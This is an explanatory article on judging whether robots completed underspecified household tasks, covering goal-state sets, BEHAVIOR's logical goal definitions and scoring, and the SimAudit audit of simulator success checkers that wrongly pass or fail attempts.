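# Ambiguous and underspecified goal states in judging physical task completion

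## What an instruction leaves open about the finished state

Robots meant for homes and workplaces usually receive their tasks as short instructions in ordinary language, such as "put the cup away" or "close the drawer". After each attempt, a person or a program has to decide whether the robot did the task, but the instruction only partly specifies what counts as success. Researchers call a recorded attempt a rollout, and they compare robots in simulation mainly by the share of rollouts judged successful.

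Suppose someone tells a robot to put away a cup that is on a kitchen counter. The shelf with the other cups would be acceptable, and in many kitchens so would a hook under the cabinet. If the cup is dirty, the dishwasher may be the only right place. The back of the counter is doubtful, and the oven is wrong even though the cup would be out of sight there. The options change in a kitchen without hooks or a dishwasher, and two people who share a kitchen may still disagree about whether the hook is acceptable.

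### The goal as a set of end states

Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, proposed a standard task for research on robots and simulated agents: given a physical environment, bring it into a specified state. They describe the environment by the position and orientation of every rigid part in it, with a cabinet's door counting separately from its frame. If S is the collection of all such states, the goal is a subset S* of S, and the agent succeeds by reaching any member of S*. One way to fix the subset is a list of goal predicates, which are true-or-false statements about objects, such as inside(cup, cabinet). S* then consists of the states in which every predicate on the list holds. (BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of household activities, writes its goals as logical conditions of this kind.)

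The same idea applies to everyday requests. For the purpose of judging a result, an instruction's meaning is the set of acceptable end states, the final arrangements that satisfy it for a given user in a given scene. An instruction i, a scene c and a user u determine this set, A(i, c, u). To judge a rollout successful is to claim that its final state s belongs to A(i, c, u). The success criterion is the rule, written or unwritten, that decides which states belong. A judge can therefore be wrong about the state the rollout ended in, s, or about which states are acceptable, A.

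In a simulator, an experiment's designer can write down S* and check the outcome against it, but nobody does that for a spoken request. Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, treat the goal states of an underspecified instruction as a hidden set that the robot must infer from the words and from what it observes during the task. In their formal model, the robot ends a task by reporting that it has finished, and receives +1 if the current state is in the hidden set and −1 if it is not. A robot that infers the wrong set is therefore penalized even when it carries out its plan perfectly.

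Batra and colleagues list five ways to communicate a goal, and all of them leave some ambiguity. A geometric specification may give an object's full position and orientation, or only its centre of mass, in which case a cup may end up lying on its side. A photograph specifies only what the camera saw, so an object missing from the picture could go in any hidden place. Language is "typically underspecified", in their words, and several goal states may fulfil one sentence. Predicates are exact once someone has defined each of them with a program or a trained classifier, but those definitions have to settle questions such as how far a cup may overhang the edge and still be "on" the shelf. In the last option, the agent receives no description but explores the room in its goal condition. When it later has to restore the room, it must work out which features mattered.

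A set of end states also doesn't specify the route. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a reward signal can convey to a learning agent. It defines a task more broadly, as a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing actions) or as an ordering over policies or whole trajectories. One of its examples is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else a subgoal in under twenty, which no list of final arrangements can express. The route matters less for putting a cup away, but people may find it hard to say whether it matters to them, because they tend to think of tasks as steps. *Distill* (2026), a method for specifying robot tasks, therefore takes a user's list of steps and checks, for each one, whether the user wants that particular action or only its result. For example, if the user only cares that a hospital doctor ends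 up with the ibuprofen, the robot can have a nurse deliver it.

### Ways in which the finished state can be open

In the strict sense, an instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, criticize robotics papers for using the word for almost any lack of clarity, and reserve it for this case. Their example is "pick up the apple on the table" when several apples lie there. The action can be ambiguous as well as the object. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Deal with the cup", which could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away. A cup in the bin satisfies the last reading but not the first, and one question to the user would settle which applies. Numbers can be ambiguous too. *RobotWorld* (2026), a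 benchmark of simulated robot tasks, distinguishes placing exactly three fruits on a plate from placing at least three, and a plate with four fruits passes only the second test.

Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on what is in the room. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) observe in *AmbiK*, a set of kitchen instructions, that "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous only when there is more than one cup.

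An instruction can also be vague, which is different from being ambiguous. "Open the drawer" has only one reading, but no sharp threshold separates an open drawer from one that is merely ajar. A drawer pulled out by twenty centimetres is open, but people will hesitate to say so at two centimetres. Asking the user what "open" means helps little, because somebody still has to choose a cut-off, and any choice will be partly arbitrary. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for judging household robots, sorts the final position of a door into closed, gap and open. This records the middle case, but a yes-or-no verdict still needs a cut-off. An instruction can be both ambiguous and vague. In an example from Sun and colleagues, "move closer to the table", said in a room with several tables, is ambiguous about which table is meant and vague about the distance.

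Often the criterion is clear, but many final states satisfy it. Batra and colleagues note that a book may lie anywhere on a table, whereas a flower has to go into a narrow vase. Problems arise only if the judge accepts fewer solutions than the user does, typically because the test writer had one particular solution in mind. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), a project that builds simulated tasks from real scenes, advises test writers to accept the reasonable range of outcomes and not to invent an exact destination or orientation just because a reference run happened to end there.

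The correct finished state can also depend on the user. One person keeps cups beside the kettle and another keeps them above the sink, but both may say "put the cup away." A user may also accept more than one arrangement. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) describes a person who cares that the mugs stay together but puts them on the left or the right shelf interchangeably. A robot that knows only what most people do cannot infer these preferences from the instruction, and Ivanova and colleagues hold that a good model should always ask when the answer depends on human preferences.

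Users also expect things they never mention. Someone who asks for a salad assumes the cook will wash the vegetables. Ivanova and colleagues explain this by the philosopher Paul Grice's cooperative principles, according to which speakers say as much as the listener needs, so a person who wants the vegetables unwashed has to say so. These unstated constraints shrink the set of acceptable end states. A cup on the right shelf is a poor result if the robot swept a glass to the floor to make room. Batra and colleagues therefore give no credit to an agent that fails a separate "do no harm" test on the rest of the scene. However, a judge can easily mistake an invented constraint for a real one. Lyu and colleagues describe a model that, given only the instruction to place an object inside a cabinet, may also require the robot to close the door, even though it was open from the start.

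The last gap is duration. "Stack the blocks" does not specify how long the stack must stand. The rigid-body states in Batra and colleagues' definition do not include time, so a stack that is about to topple can satisfy every predicate for an instant. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired faulty success tests in simulators and counted a success only after the conditions had held for one second. This sensible convention excludes the toppling stack, but nobody could derive one second from the instruction. *RoboUniverse-10K* tells test writers not to make up a hold duration that the task does not need. Duration is central to "keep the door closed", which is a maintenance goal because it requires a state to continue.

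### An unclear criterion and unclear evidence

What counts as success is a separate question from whether it happened. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*: the state of the environment can be hard to identify from pixels, and what counts as a successful state can be unsettled. Lyu and colleagues think that human judges do well because they decide what counts as success before they look at the evidence.

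An attempt at "close the drawer" can be hard to judge because the criterion is unclear or because the evidence is. If a good side view shows the drawer sticking out by a centimetre, everyone who watches the video agrees about the gap but may still disagree about whether the drawer is closed. Asking the user what counts as closed would settle this, but a second camera would not. If the user has said that the drawer must be flush with the cabinet, but the robot's arm blocks the camera for the final seconds, the criterion is exact and nobody can tell whether the robot met it. Resolving this takes a second camera, not another question to the user.

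Both the outcome and the goal can be unclear in a single attempt. A robot puts a cup into a cabinet, the door swings shut, and the recording ends on the closed door. The cup may be standing or lying on its side, and the video does not show which. The instruction also did not specify whether a cup on its side counts as put away.

Evidence of contact is often unclear. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a collection of robot attempts for testing automatic judges, mentions a peg that stops just short of insertion and a gripper that appears closed but never touches the object. In both cases the criterion is clear but the image is misleading. *RobotWorld* cautions that an agent's claim of success can be as insufficient as a favourable final image, so the robot's own report cannot replace a better view.

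Raters may disagree about whether a task succeeded because they saw different things in the recording or because they applied different standards to the same thing. A label of "success" or "failure" does not distinguish between these. Du and colleagues had people label recordings and took the majority vote where they disagreed. This is a reasonable way to get one answer per recording, but it does not show why the minority disagreed.

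### Wrong verdicts and their uses

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robots, defines a judge as a mapping from a context and a candidate to a score. The context contains the observations, the goal and possibly an instruction, and the candidate is the behaviour being judged. The judge can be a person. In simulators it is usually a success checker, hand-written code that reads the simulator's internal state. A success detector is a learned model that uses images or video and the instruction. It is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Some methods instead use signals from inside the robot's own control model, such as its uncertainty about the next action.

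A yes-or-no verdict can be wrong either by accepting an attempt that failed (a false success) or by rejecting one that succeeded (a false rejection). Song and colleagues call these errors phantom success and silent failure, and they define the correct verdict as the judgement of a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene. If the instruction was to shake a bottle and the robot only lifted it, the attempt clearly failed by this standard, but whether the drawer open by one centimetre counts as a success depends on who is judging.

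Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor summary of these errors when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 attempts succeeded, a judge that answers "success" every time is right 90 per cent of the time and has detected nothing. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of successes judged correctly + share of failures judged correctly)

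The judge that always answers "success" gets ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.50, and so on average does one that tosses a coin.

The verdicts are then used, often as though they were certain. Navasardyan and colleagues name four uses: as the reward in training, as a filter on training data, as the basis for ranking policies, and as the trigger for another try. A false success used as a reward strengthens the behaviour that failed. Used as a filter, it lets a failed attempt into the training data as an example to copy. When the verdict decides whether to try again, a false success means the robot leaves the cup where it is, while a false rejection makes it redo finished work.

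### A cup and twelve places

A kitchen has 12 places where a robot could leave a cup. Five of them are acceptable by general custom, but this user accepts only 2 of those 5. The robot knows the custom but not the user's preferences, so it picks one of the 5 at random, each with equal probability. The judge sees the cup clearly and also applies the custom.

The judge passes the robot every time, which is always correct by the judge's own standard. By the user's standard, the cup is in the wrong place in 3 cases out of 5. Measured against the user's standard, the judge passes every success but also every failure, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.50, the same as guessing. A better camera would not change that figure, because the judge never misread the scene.

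A judge with too narrow a standard makes the opposite error and rejects acceptable results. If the user accepts either of two places but the judge accepts only the shelf used in a demonstration, a robot that alternates between the two will fail half its tests despite completing the task correctly every time.

The judge that follows general custom scores much higher when the robot is worse. If a clumsy robot picks evenly among all 12 places, the user rejects 10 of them and the judge correctly rejects 7 of those. The judge's balanced accuracy against the user's standard therefore rises to ½ × (1 + 0.7) = 0.85. The judge applies the same rule as before, but its score rises because the clumsy robot also leaves the cup in 7 places that almost anyone would reject and that the more sensible robot never uses.

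## BEHAVIOR: household goals written as logical conditions

*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) specifies in advance the acceptable end states for 100 household activities, such as cleaning a bathtub or packing a picnic. The activities come from a US government survey of how Americans spend their time. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the benchmark to 1,000 activities, mostly those that scored highest in a survey of 1,461 people about what they wanted robots to do for them.

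Both benchmarks define an activity by the states in which it may begin and the states that count as finished. A toy can lie in a box in infinitely many positions, so nobody can list all these states. The definitions instead describe them in the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language (BDDL), a notation based on predicate logic.

### From physics to true and false

A BDDL goal consists of predicates such as ontop(cup, shelf), combined with words like "and", "or" and "not". The simulator tracks every object's position and, where relevant, its joints and temperature. For each predicate, a short piece of code uses these values to determine whether it is true or false. The checks below come from BEHAVIOR-1K, which adapted them from the earlier benchmark's simulator.

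| Predicate | What the simulator checks |
|---|---|
| ontop(a, b) | b is directly below a's centre of mass and not above it, and the two touch |
| inside(a, b) | along two perpendicular lines through a's centre of mass, b lies on both sides |
| nextto(a, b) | the two are level, and the gap between them is small relative to their size |
| open(a) | at least one relevant joint is past 5 per cent of its range |
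| cooked(a) | a's highest temperature so far reached its cooking point but not its burning point |
| filled(a, liquid) | the liquid takes up more than half of a's inner volume |
| covered(a, dust) | at least 50 simulated particles of dust are on a |

These rules settle questions that an instruction in English leaves open. A cup overhanging the edge of a shelf counts as on the shelf until its centre of mass passes the edge, which is roughly when it would start to fall. A drawer that can slide out 40 centimetres counts as open once it is more than 2 centimetres out. A chicken leg counts as cooked once it reaches 74 °C, even if it later cools, because the check uses its highest recorded temperature. The code doesn't need a camera, so unclear evidence doesn't affect these verdicts, and any dispute about them is about the criterion.

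Quantifiers apply a condition to a category of objects. With forall, the condition must hold for every toy in the scene. With exists, it must hold for at least one toy, and with forn, for at least n. Forpairs matches the members of two categories one to one, such as apples with jars, until at least one category runs out. Srivastava and colleagues added forn and forpairs to standard logic to make goals easier to write, since most of the people writing them could not be expected to know any logic.

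### Who wrote the goals

To keep researchers' biases out of the definitions, Srivastava and colleagues hired freelancers in the United States to write them, through the website Upwork, and paid 15 dollars per definition. A freelancer received the name of an activity, sometimes with a number added, as in "packing four lunches". The freelancer chose the relevant rooms and furniture, and then smaller objects from a list that the researchers had drawn up mainly from wikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The freelancer then assembled the initial and goal conditions from visual blocks, which software translated into BDDL. By pressing a button, the freelancer could test the draft in up to three simulated homes and see whether the scene could exist there and whether the goal was feasible.

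Each of the 100 activities in BEHAVIOR received two definitions. Srivastava and colleagues present this as a way to formalize the "inherent subjectivity and situationality" of household activities. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 activities but only one definition for each. Experienced data annotators rated how reasonable these definitions were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 4.975.

That score is very high, but the question was easy. One definition of packing a lunch in the 2021 benchmark requires a hamburger, an apple and water in a basket on the countertop. A rater would have no reason to object to this lunch. Under the same definition, however, a robot that packs a good lunch without the hamburger fails. Nobody asked the raters which acceptable results a formula excludes, so the score doesn't measure this problem.

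### Serving hors d'oeuvres, line by line

One published definition from the 2021 benchmark covers serving hors d'oeuvres. It opens with a list of objects: two trays, two sausages, two cherries, a countertop, an oven and a refrigerator. The initial conditions put both trays on the countertop, the sausages in the oven and the cherries in the refrigerator. Three more lines require the countertop, the oven and the refrigerator to be in a kitchen. Everything else about the scene is free, so the simulator can set up the activity in different homes. The goal, without the numbering that BDDL attaches to each word, is:

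```
(and
  (exists (tray)
    (and (forall (sausage) (ontop sausage tray))
         (forall (cherry) (not (ontop cherry tray)))))
  (exists (tray)
    (and (forall (cherry) (ontop cherry tray))
         (forall (sausage) (not (ontop sausage tray))))))
```

The opening "and" means that both blocks below it must hold. The upper block begins with "exists", so at least one tray must meet its conditions. Its next line requires every sausage to be on that tray, and the line after that requires every cherry to be off it. The lower block requires a tray with all the cherries and no sausages. A single tray cannot satisfy both blocks, so the sausages have to go on one tray and the cherries on the other, but it doesn't matter which tray holds which food.

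Many odd results satisfy the goal. The sausages may be cold and piled in a heap, and the oven door may be open. The trays may be on the floor, since only the initial conditions put them on the countertop. The goal has no condition about guests, a table, or anything else that would distinguish serving food from sorting it. But putting a sausage and a cherry on each tray would fail, although most guests would be happy with that.

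### Counting the acceptable end states

Suppose the goal is forpairs with two apples and two jars. Apple 1 can go into jar 1 and apple 2 into jar 2, or the other way round. Each of these assignments is a grounded goal, meaning one concrete way to satisfy the general condition. With n apples and n jars, the first apple can go into any of n jars, the next into any of the n − 1 that remain, and so on. The number of grounded goals is therefore

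n × (n − 1) × … × 1 = n!

One short formula gives 6 grounded goals for three pairs, 120 for five and 5,040 for seven. Each grounded goal still covers infinitely many physical states, because an apple may lie anywhere in its jar.

A small change to the formula changes the set of accepted results considerably. A freelancer could also have written that for every apple there exists a jar that contains it. Apples could then share a jar, so n apples and n jars would allow nⁿ assignments. For four apples and four jars, that is 256 instead of 24, including some with all four apples in the same jar. Forpairs can leave objects out when the numbers are unequal. With three apples and two jars, the condition holds once each jar contains an apple, even if the third apple is still on the floor.

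Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used the original 100 activities in *Embodied Agent Interface* to test how well language models plan. They report an average of 6.7 "grounded goals" and 4,164.4 "goal options" per task. Their "grounded goals" are single conditions, such as one particular apple being in one particular jar. Their summary table lists 673 such conditions for 100 tasks, or 6.73 per task, with 153 about the state of an object and 520 about relations between objects. Their "goal options" are complete alternatives, which are grounded goals in the sense used above. An average activity thus requires about seven conditions to be true together, and there are thousands of ways to choose which objects they are true of.

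The mean of 4,164.4 alternatives per activity may not be typical, because factorials grow so fast. A single activity with nine matched pairs would account for 9! = 362,880 of the 416,440 alternatives across all 100 activities, leaving an average of about 540 for each of the other 99.

### Partial credit

The simulator doesn't have to list the alternatives to give a yes-or-no verdict, since it can evaluate the formula directly. It does need them for partial credit. The main score in the 2021 benchmark, Q, takes each grounded goal in turn, calculates the share of its conditions that currently hold, and keeps the highest share:

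Q = max over all grounded goals of (conditions that hold ÷ conditions in that grounded goal)

Q is the maximum score over the acceptable pairings of apples and jars, so a robot doesn't lose points for a choice that doesn't affect whether the goal is met. If it has put two of three apples into jars, the best-scoring pairing includes those two placements, and the score is 2/3 whichever jars the robot used.

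Q is less sensible when a goal contains negations. A grounded goal for the hors d'oeuvres has eight conditions: four that place a piece of food on its tray and four that keep the food off the wrong tray. All the food starts in the oven or the refrigerator, so the four negative conditions already hold, and a robot that does nothing scores 4/8 = 0.50 by the published formula. A robot that puts everything on one tray also scores 0.50, because half the food meets both of its conditions and the other half meets neither. Putting only the sausages on a tray scores 6/8 = 0.75, although half the food is still in the refrigerator. These scores are not comparable with those for the apples, where doing nothing scores 0.

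This matters because Srivastava and colleagues also used Q as the reward when they trained simulated robots. BEHAVIOR-1K instead rewarded task success and used Q only as an additional measure. Q differed little from the success rate there. The best method completed 55, 63 and 88 per cent of its attempts at the three test activities, and its average Q was 0.59, 0.68 and 0.88. Two of those activities were putting pumpkins into a drawer and throwing bottles and cups into a bin, so their goals had no negative conditions to inflate the score.

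### A window open by a crack

The predicates apply sharp cut-offs to vague words like "open". Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a common problem in the earlier benchmark. Moving a window slightly can change the predicate from "not open" to "open" and complete the activity, although few people would call the window open. The simulator's scene setup could make this worse. To create a window that was "not open", it moved the window to a random position below the cut-off. With the cut-off at 5 per cent, a window might start at 4.9 per cent, and a slight nudge would complete the task.

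The fix is to use a pair of predicates with a gap between them. A window can now be open, closed, or, in the middle zone, neither. Filled and empty form another such pair, as do folded and unfolded. The freelancers still saw only one word of each pair and could put "not" in front of it. Software then used a standard rule of logic to move every "not" next to the predicate it applied to, and replaced "not open" with "closed" throughout the definition. For example, "not (window 1 open and window 2 open)" first becomes "window 1 not open or window 2 not open" and then "window 1 closed or window 2 closed".

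A window that has to start closed can no longer begin at 4.9 per cent open, unless the cut-off for closed is at least that high. The robot has to move it across the whole middle zone before it counts as open. When the goal is a closed window, leaving it open a crack is no longer enough. How much the repair helps depends on the width of the middle zone, and the published table of checks gives the 5 per cent cut-off for open but no figure for closed.

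Vagueness remains at both ends of the zone, where there are now two sharp cut-offs instead of one. The verdict on the activity is still yes or no, so a window in the middle zone fails whether the goal was to open or close it. This is probably the better error, because people who ask for a window to be opened or closed rarely want it left ajar.

The replacement also relies on a guess about what the freelancers meant. Li, Zhang and colleagues call it a strong but generally safe assumption that "not filled" means "empty", because people tend to leave out what seems obvious. The assumption fails for some requests. Someone who writes that a bin must not be filled may accept one that is a third full, but the new condition would reject it. Most predicates also have no such counterpart, so a single threshold separates the two states. A dryer with 50 particles of dust counts as covered in dust, and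 removing one particle makes it clean.

BEHAVIOR-1K also had to fix a problem with liquids. If a scene contained two separately named bottles of orange juice, a robot could fill a glass with some juice from each. The goal "there exists a juice that fills the glass" would be false, because neither juice filled the glass alone. The benchmark now allows only one instance of each substance per definition, so the mixed glass passes, but a definition can no longer require some of the juice to be cold and the rest warm.

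### Petting a cat

Some tasks don't change any state that a predicate could check. After a robot pets a cat, the room looks as it did before, so the final state is the same whether or not the robot did the task. BEHAVIOR avoids this problem by choosing only activities whose goals concern states, and BEHAVIOR-1K dropped activities with live animals or other people before its survey.

VirtualHome, an older simulator, represents household tasks as scripts of actions such as "put the glass on the table". It came with recorded scripts and final states but without exact goals. The final states were a poor substitute because in a run of "turn on the light", the person might also have sat down, and sitting would then look like part of the goal. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for what all runs of the same task had in common at the end, and added missing goals by hand. For the task of petting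 a cat, they made the action of touching the cat a goal. Of the 801 goals they annotated, 162 are actions of this type.

Their goals have the form

action 1, then action 2, …, then (condition 1 and condition 2 and …)

In VirtualHome, the checker searches the record of the attempt for the required actions in the right order, and tests the conditions on the final state. Two attempts that end in the same state can therefore get different verdicts, for example because only one robot touched the cat. In BEHAVIOR they would get the same verdict, except when a predicate like cooked depends on the past. Action goals also matter for planning, because a program that searches only for a way to reach a final state need not include an action like reading a book, which changes nothing in VirtualHome.

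A required action can still be a crude criterion, because the simulator records only that a touch occurred. One tap on the head satisfies the goal as well as five minutes of stroking. Outside a simulator, there is no ready-made list of actions, so somebody would have to recognize the touch on video.

BEHAVIOR's treatment of cooking suggests another solution. The simulator stores the highest temperature an object has reached, so a past event becomes part of the present state. A designer could likewise store the number of strokes a cat has received and write an ordinary state goal about that number.

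### What depends on the author

A formula makes the verdict repeatable, because anyone who runs the same checks on the same final state gets the same answer, in any home and with any number of toys. How often that answer agrees with people who watch the attempt depends on what the formula's author wrote.

In BEHAVIOR-1K, the goal for cleaning a laundry room requires that no dust covers the dryer, no mould covers the washing machine, and the washing machine is filled with vinegar. Vinegar removes mould, and the freelancer who wrote this evidently had the cleaning process in mind. But the condition applies to the finished state, so the machine must end up more than half full of vinegar. A robot that removed the mould and then drained the machine would fail. Audits of hand-written success checkers look for errors of this kind, but here the error is in the definition, which the code implements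 exactly.

The definition of cleaning the bottom of an iron is too permissive. The iron starts switched on, on an ironing board that also has a newspaper on it. The goal requires only that tarnish no longer covers the iron, so a robot can pass even if it leaves the hot iron on the newspaper.

When a goal includes its author's private assumptions, other people's correct answers can also look wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues asked 18 language models to translate activities into formal goals. The annotated goal for cleaning sneakers required the shoes to be on the floor, and no model included that condition. The researchers attribute this to a habit of leaving out spatial details that people take for granted in conversation. That may be part of the reason, but "cleaning sneakers" does not specify where the shoes should end up, and someone who put them on a rack would have cleaned them just as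 well. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 82.7 per cent on a measure of overlap with the annotated goals. An unknown part of the missing 17.3 points reflects disagreement with the freelancers who wrote the goals rather than failure to understand the task.

Better-written goals could fix the problems with the vinegar and the iron, but neatness is harder to specify. BDDL can require every book to be on the shelf, but a heap of books satisfies that as well as a straight row does. It can express sorting by category, as with the two trays, and that a towel is folded, but the published predicates include none for straight, evenly spaced or symmetrical. Li, Zhang and colleagues excluded setting up a nativity scene because the arrangement was too fine-grained for BDDL, and sweetening food because the robot would have to taste it. Both benchmarks measure how far a robot displaced objects during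 an attempt, but they report this as efficiency, so a robot that leaves the rest of the room in disorder can still succeed.

A programmer could add a predicate for "straight" with a tolerance of a few degrees. This would help only if people agreed on the tolerance and on whether they wanted the books straight. In the notation A(i, c, u), the acceptable end states depend on the instruction, the scene and the user. BDDL adapts well to the scene because forall and exists apply to whatever objects are there, but it doesn't adapt to the user, because u is always the freelancer who wrote the definition.

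## SimAudit: checkers that test less or more than the instruction

BEHAVIOR defines the goal as a formula, so a robot that satisfies the formula has completed the task by definition. Many other simulated benchmarks give the robot an instruction in English and use a separately written checker to determine success, so the instruction and the checker can describe different outcomes. Song and colleagues built SimAudit, a pipeline in which language models search for such differences, and applied it to three benchmarks that researchers use to rank robot policies.

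### The benchmarks and their scripted experts

*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers 50 tasks for two-armed robots, such as passing a block from one hand to the other. For each task, a language model writes a program that serves as a scripted expert. A second model watches ten simulated runs and reports what went wrong, and the first then revises the program. A language model also wrote the sentence templates and object descriptions that software combines into instructions.

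*RoboCasa365* (2026) covers 365 everyday tasks in simulated kitchens. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 on real robots and has a public leaderboard. The simulated tasks test five abilities, including memory, precision and following open-vocabulary instructions.

RoboTwin 2.0 keeps a test scene only if the scripted expert passes the checker in it. This shows that the task is feasible and that the checker accepts at least one way of doing it, but it doesn't test the checker on states the expert never reaches. In the bottle-shaking task, the expert always shakes the bottle, so a checker that tests only whether the bottle has left the table is correct every time. In another task, the instruction only asks the robot to pick up one bottle with each arm, but the expert also brings the bottles to the middle of the table, so a checker that requires this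 position looks correct too. A learned policy may lift the bottle without shaking it, which the first checker would wrongly pass, or pick up both bottles and hold them somewhere else, which the second would wrongly fail.

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own simulated tasks in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They write that the predicates are "heavily influenced" by the "nominal strategy" the task's designer has in mind. One task is to turn a large container upside down, and two of its six milestones are that the right hand has touched the container and that the left hand has touched it. A robot that flipped the container with one hand would lose partial credit despite getting the correct result.

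A time limit can have the same effect. Their policies turned a mug the right way up more often on real robots than in simulation, where every attempt ended after a fixed time. When the researchers applied the same limit to the real attempts, the success rate was similarly low.

### Read, guess, stage, review

SimAudit checks each task in four stages. In the first, *read*, a language model writes down what must be true when the task is done, using only the instruction, and then what the checker accepts, using only the code. This separation is meant to keep the code from influencing how the model reads the instruction. One RoboTwin task is to place an object, such as a computer mouse, on a stand. Its checker accepts any state in which the object is within 3 centimetres horizontally of the stand and both grippers have been commanded to open. It doesn't test the object's height or whether the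 object touches the stand.

In the second stage, *guess*, the model proposes up to four states in which the checker's verdict and a person's would differ. In one guess for the stand, the robot holds the object above it and never puts the object down. In another, the robot puts the object down off-centre but within the tolerance.

The third stage, called *stage*, builds these states in the unmodified simulator, using the benchmark's own robot motions where possible. The program for the first guess picked up a mouse, carried it over the stand, raised it and sent the command to open the gripper. One simulation step later, the checker returned success and the episode ended, with the mouse still in the gripper 21 centimetres above the stand.

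In the last stage, *review*, a vision-language model receives pictures of the scene from several cameras, the instruction, and the checker's verdict, but not the code. It discards a case if the pictures don't show the error, if the accepted state is a reasonable success, or if the state could exist only because a program set an object's position directly, such as a cup floating in the air.

The audit covered 142 tasks. Song and colleagues write that it included every task in the three benchmarks, but at most 92 of the 142 come from RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo, so most of RoboCasa365's 365 tasks must have been left out. The model proposed 568 states, the maximum of four per task. The checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. Reviewing these cases and removing duplicates left 61 distinct defects in 49 tasks. Forty of the defects are false successes and 21 are false rejections.

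On RoboTwin 2.0, 91 states reached review and 31 remained afterward. The reviewer rejected 37 as physically unrealistic, 19 because the pictures contradicted the claim or showed a reasonable success, 3 because the pictures did not show the state, and 1 because it repeated a known defect. The whole process took 18 minutes and cost 78 cents per task, or about 43 hours and 111 dollars for all 142 tasks.

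### Five causes

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause.

| Cause | Example | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A bottle counts as shaken once the robot has lifted it 3 cm | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| Unstated requirement | A stapler on the right mat fails because it is turned by 5 degrees | 5 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Proxy signal | A mouse counts as placed while the gripper holds it above the stand | 15 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
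| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside the cup | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Transient success | Three stacked blocks pass and are falling within 60 milliseconds | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Four of the causes each produce only one kind of error because of how they change the set of states the checker accepts. As before, A is the set of acceptable end states, and C is the set that the checker accepts. A checker normally passes an attempt only if all its conditions hold. If it lacks a necessary condition and is otherwise correct, C contains all of A plus some states outside it, so the checker can pass a failed attempt but cannot reject a good one. If it has an extra condition instead, C contains only part of A, so every attempt that passes is good, but some good attempts fail. Loose geometry and accepting a state that holds only for a moment both enlarge C, as a missing condition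 does.

A proxy signal can cause both false successes and false rejections because the checker tests a different condition from the intended one. RoboTwin's checkers infer whether a gripper is open from the last command it received, not from the position of its fingers. A command above 0.8 counts as released, and one below 0.2 counts as grasped. The mouse passes because the command arrives before the fingers move. In another task, the cup is on its coaster and the arm has moved away, but the attempt fails while the command is 0.7. Proxy signals account for 10 false successes and 6 false rejections.

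The benchmarks' checkers tend to have different flaws. In RoboCasa365, 17 of 18 defects are false successes. Many of its tasks call the same few helper functions, which test only contact and horizontal distance, so one lenient rule affects every task that uses it. For example, fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as being in the colander. In RoboDojo, 9 of 12 defects are false rejections, most often because the checker requires a particular orientation for an object that looks the same after a half turn, such as the digit 8. RoboTwin 2.0 has 20 false successes and 11 false rejections. A general claim that simulators exaggerate what robots can do therefore fits RoboCasa365 but not RoboDojo, whose defects mostly understate it.

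### Rescoring released policies

A checker's defect affects a benchmark's results only if real policies trigger it, so Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and applied the old and new versions to the same attempts. The repaired checkers detect a grasp from the forces between the gripper and the object, test exactly the conditions in the instruction, and require success to last for one second. They still accepted 1,233 attempts by the scripted experts, so the repairs had not made the tasks impossible.

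| Benchmark | Policy | Success before repair (%) | Success after repair (%) | Verdicts changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | LingBot-VA | 93.1 | 90.0 | 3.1 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | π0.5 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 5.6 |
| RoboCasa365 | GR00T N1.5, all training data | 41.2 | 38.8 | 2.4 |
| RoboCasa365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| RoboDojo | Rex-M1 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 4.5 |
| RoboDojo | VPP | 30.0 | 39.1 | 9.1 |

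The share of verdicts that change can be larger than the change in success rate, because some attempts gain credit while others lose it. The largest share was 9.1 per cent, for VPP on RoboDojo. Song and colleagues ran only the 11 RoboDojo tasks with known defects, in ten layouts each, so this is 10 of 110 attempts. If no verdict changed on the other 31 simulated tasks, the share across the whole benchmark would be about 2.4 per cent. The RoboCasa365 figures also cover only tasks with known defects, 13 in all. The RoboTwin 2.0 figures cover all 50 tasks, so they are a better guide to what a benchmark user would see.

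The policies ranked in the same order on all three benchmarks after the repair, though on RoboDojo Rex-M1's lead over VPP fell from 6 attempts out of 110 to 1.

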